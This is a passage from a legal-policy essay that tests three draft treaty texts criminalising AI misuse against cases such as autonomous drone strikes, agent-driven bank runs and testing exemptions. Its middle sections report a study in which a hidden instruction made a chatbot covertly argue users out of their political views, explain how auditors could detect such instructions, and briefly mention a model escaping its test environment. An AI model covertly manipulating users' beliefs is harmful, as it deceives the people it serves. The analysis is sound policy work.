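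Social scoring is on the list, but the ministry would argue that its scheme protects public order. Human rights law allows some restrictions for that purpose if they are proportionate, so a judge would have to decide whether the scheme is. The judge would also have to decide whether it meets the threshold, because it covers the whole population but the harm to each person, such as missing a train, is not fatal. The EU's list also leaves proportionality to judgement in its item on social scoring.

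The residual clause in Draft B does not clearly change any of the six verdicts. This is partly because of the examples chosen: four of the uses are on the list or close to it, and the bank run resembles nothing on it. The clause would matter for uses that are similar to a listed one but not covered by it. If the criminal had attacked air traffic control instead of the grid, Draft A would not apply, because (b) names only electricity, water and medical care. Draft B almost certainly would.

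### A strike that nobody approved

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes United Nations guidance that describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The drone fits this description. But the officer who launched it and set it to patrol a certain area for six hours would say that doing so was the decision to attack. The wording of (c) favours the prosecutor, who would reply that nobody decided to attack the people in the truck, because nobody knew they were there.

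The officer's strike may still fall outside the general definition. If the truck was carrying enemy soldiers in wartime, the laws of war may have permitted the strike. It would then have a justification in international law and would not be a prohibited use, even though it matches (c). The same reasoning prevents the Kampala list from making self-defence a crime, but here it would leave (c) covering only killings that were already illegal. Drafters who wanted to ban autonomous killing itself would have to exclude that justification for (c).

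Draft C instead applies a test based on risk. Suppose human crews hit the wrong vehicle in 3 strikes out of 100, while the drone does so in 2. The army could argue that the drone reduces the risk of serious harm, and a judge might well agree. Many people who want a human to decide on each killing would object to the drone even if it never made a mistake. Drafters can write that objection into a list of prohibited uses, but not into a test based on risk.

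### Hidden and open persuasion

Item (d) responds to a common fear that a company could quietly change what millions of its users believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this under fairly realistic conditions in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

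One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. The chatbot was told to raise the subject at most once in a conversation, and only when it was relevant, such as when somebody asked about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. At the end, each person in one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

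Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. One open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a scale combining three questions, the covert effect was small but detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary), and the open effect was 0.36.

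Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject of the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Those who did typically read about 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 when the argument was made openly. Some also noticed the covert argument, and on average the group rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did and was less willing to keep using it.

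The comparison somewhat flatters open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect immediately after the conversation and cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later. In an earlier part of the study, about social media, 60 percent of the initial effect remained after three weeks. If the effect on opinions about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be

0.36 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations,

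which is still more than six times the covert effect.

Item (d) therefore prohibits the practice that moved opinion by 1 point and permits the one that moved it by 21. Draft B does not change this, because a court applying the residual clause would look for concealment, the trait that makes the practice in (d) objectionable, and an open argument lacks it.

The omission is easier to defend than it appears from the figures. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. In the experiments reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI was more persuasive than championship debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. It would be strange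 to make the AI's fundraising a crime because it worked better than the canvassers'. A court applying Draft C would also struggle to call a change of mind "serious harm" when it resulted from hearing good arguments.

Open persuasion also needs a willing listener. Only about 0.7 percent of conversations on the researchers' platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. To move average opinion as far as the covert instruction did, open conversations would have to reach

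0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 9 percent of users,

assuming that those users respond as the participants did. People who choose to discuss politics tend to be harder to persuade, so the real figure is probably higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in real campaigns. But Velez and colleagues warn that even an effect as small as the covert one could matter in a close election.

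The main difficulty in applying (d) is the threshold. The company has plainly deceived its users, which satisfies "character", but the effect on any one of them is slight. Scale depends on the number of users. If covert argument moves opinion by 1 percentage point, a chatbot with 10 million users changes the answers of 100,000 people, while one with 5,000 users changes 50. The company's lawyer could not say how many users the chatbot would need for the deception to be a crime.

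### A bank run without a culprit

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could watch for better interest rates or signs of trouble and move deposits so fast that a bank run developed in minutes (Bot Mutiny, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs*, 2026). He also said that traders who rely on a few models trained on similar data could react alike (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026).

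These warnings are about bank runs by AI agents, which have not happened. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that experts see two obstacles, technical hurdles and customers who seldom move their money. Both may shrink as more people hand routine decisions to agents.

Suppose a bank can raise $9 billion in a day. A false rumour spreads, and within an hour the agents of 30,000 small firms each withdraw $400,000. Together they take out

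30,000 × $400,000 = $12 billion,

and the bank fails.

Draft A does not apply, because no item covers the withdrawals and no firm used AI against anybody. Each firm was protecting its own money. Draft B probably does not apply either, since every act on the list involves wronging other people.

Draft C cannot sensibly cover an individual firm either, because the bank would still have failed if any one firm had left its money there. The developer is a more plausible defendant, especially if it supplied 25,000 of the agents and had heard Barr's warning. It could have programmed the agents to check rumours or to spread withdrawals over several days. But an agent that waits may leave its owner's money in a failing bank, and the owner would then blame the developer for the delay. A judge who already knew that the bank had collapsed would have to decide how the developer should have balanced these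 risks.

All three drafts work badly here because a criminal ban needs an offender. A banking regulator could act without one, by requiring banks to check what each customer has authorised an agent to do or by limiting how quickly agents withdraw large sums. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has suggested that agents reacting in unison may require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

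### Tests that resemble crimes

The safety team's simulated attack is lawful under Draft A because a simulated grid supplies nobody with electricity. Asking a model how to make a nerve agent is also outside (e) as long as nobody makes the agent.

Tests on people are harder to classify. The persuasion experiment comes close to breaching (d), because the researchers hid an attempt to change the political opinions of 1,422 people. The participants had consented to a study in which they might see persuasive information, but they did not know which opinion the chatbot would try to change. Review boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt from full review, which suggests they saw little danger in it. A court would probably accept the participants' consent as a defence, and the researchers could also argue that the study fell below the threshold because it was small and its effect slight.

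Researchers may not want to rely on either defence when the penalty is prison. Draft C would let a judge weigh the risks of a test against what researchers learned from it, but only after the test was run. A cautious company might therefore skip a useful test, and a dangerous model could then reach the public. But Draft C would also let a court punish a team that carelessly let a model escape from its test environment. Under Drafts A and B, the court could do so only if the team meant to cause harm.

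An explicit exemption for testing would help under any draft. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits small quantities of poison for work on protection against chemical weapons, and an AI treaty could permit tests in isolation or on volunteers who know roughly what to expect. If the exemption weren't limited to such tests, a company could call the release of an unsafe product a test.

### How far aggression resembles the misuse of AI

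The Kampala definition deals with acts that are few and hard to hide, such as invading a country. In the persuasion experiment, by contrast, 3,160 people had more than 200,000 conversations in eight weeks, and the only difference between the covert chatbot and the ordinary one was a short hidden instruction.

Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect such an instruction by comparing a chatbot's answers over time. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of conversations. An auditor who had ordinary conversations with it would therefore need about 87 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing the subject even once:

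1 − 0.966⁸⁷ ≈ 95 percent.

Questions about jobs and taxes would bring up the subject sooner. But a mention alone proves nothing, so the auditor would also need an unmodified version of the chatbot for comparison. Because the chatbot argued against each user's view, the auditor would have to pose as users with different opinions. An international court that tries a handful of leaders could not do this work, so enforcement would fall to national regulators with technical staff.

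By the comparison made earlier, frequent cases favour a list, so the number of cases is no objection to one. Aggression is so rare that a list saves very little, and other reasons, such as fair warning and agreement among states, have to justify it. The rapid change in AI uses is a stronger objection. Armies had invaded and blockaded for centuries before diplomats listed those acts in 1974, whereas the first good evidence on how covert persuasion works in ordinary use appeared only in November 2026. A list drafted before then would have relied mostly on guesses about which practices were dangerous.

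The threshold transfers even less well. The Kampala threshold refers to the UN Charter, which governments and lawyers have argued about since 1945. Draft A requires that a use be "manifestly serious", but there is no comparable body of law on what counts as serious in AI.

The drafts also could not keep the leadership requirement. Unlike a defence minister, a student who adapts a chatbot to promote a cause probably has no legal advisers, so a law that covers the student has to be clearer than one written for ministers. This is a reason to prefer Draft A to Draft C, but also to remove Draft A's threshold and describe each act more exactly.

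### Whether a short list makes agreement easier

The best reply to these objections is political. States that would never accept a general ban on harmful AI might agree to ban five named acts, and an imperfect treaty may be better than none.

The history of terrorism law supports this. States have tried and failed to define terrorism in law since the 1920s, and GlobaLex's *Defining Terrorism in International Law* (2021) attributes the failure to politics rather than drafting. Some governments want to exempt people fighting foreign occupation, while others want to focus on violence by non-state groups. Diplomats instead wrote separate treaties on particular acts, such as hijacking, hostage-taking and bombing. The legal scholar Ben Saul, quoted in UNODC's *Defining terrorism*, concludes that they did this because states could not agree on "terrorism" as such. By 2018, 170 states had joined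 the 1997 treaty on bombings.

India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, but 25 years later states still had not agreed on a convention or a general definition. Rohan Perera, who chaired the UN committee working on the convention, said in IPS's *U.N. Remains Deadlocked on Defining Terrorism* (2010) that only an operational definition, like those in the treaties on particular acts, could win consensus.

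However, most of the separate treaties followed attacks that had exposed a gap in the law. Hewitt (2019) finds that some perpetrators could escape prosecution because states did not implement all twelve treaties then in force. An AI treaty that covered five acts would leave similar gaps between countries, and companies could exploit them more easily than hijackers could, by moving their computing abroad.

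Agreement on a list can also lead to something broader. A 1999 treaty makes it a crime to finance any act covered by the treaties named in its annex. It also makes it a crime to finance any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or put pressure on a government. This is a precedent for Draft B, and it is better drafted because the final clause states what the offender must intend, so a judge does not have to decide whether a new act resembles the listed ones.

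Kampala supports the reply less strongly, because the states there agreed much more readily on which acts were aggression than on who should be held responsible for them.

A short list also doesn't help much when powerful states want to keep doing what is on it. In November 2026 the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered whether to negotiate a binding treaty on a single subject, autonomous weapons. According to a campaign group cited by Jurist, 98 states supported such negotiations or were open to them. The conference works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the proposal. Governments agreed only to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

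States have sometimes accepted a general standard too, as nearly all of them did by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. By the time they negotiated it, most governments saw little military value in chemical weapons. This suggests that governments care more about what a treaty would stop them from doing than about whether it uses a list or a standard.

The political argument therefore holds mainly for acts that governments want to stop others from committing. In Draft A, those are criminal attacks on public services and weapon-making by private groups. A treaty limited to these two items could let states extradite offenders and exchange evidence, which would be useful even though both acts are already crimes in many countries. The items on social scoring, autonomous killing and covert persuasion would restrict governments themselves, so negotiators would probably drop them first.
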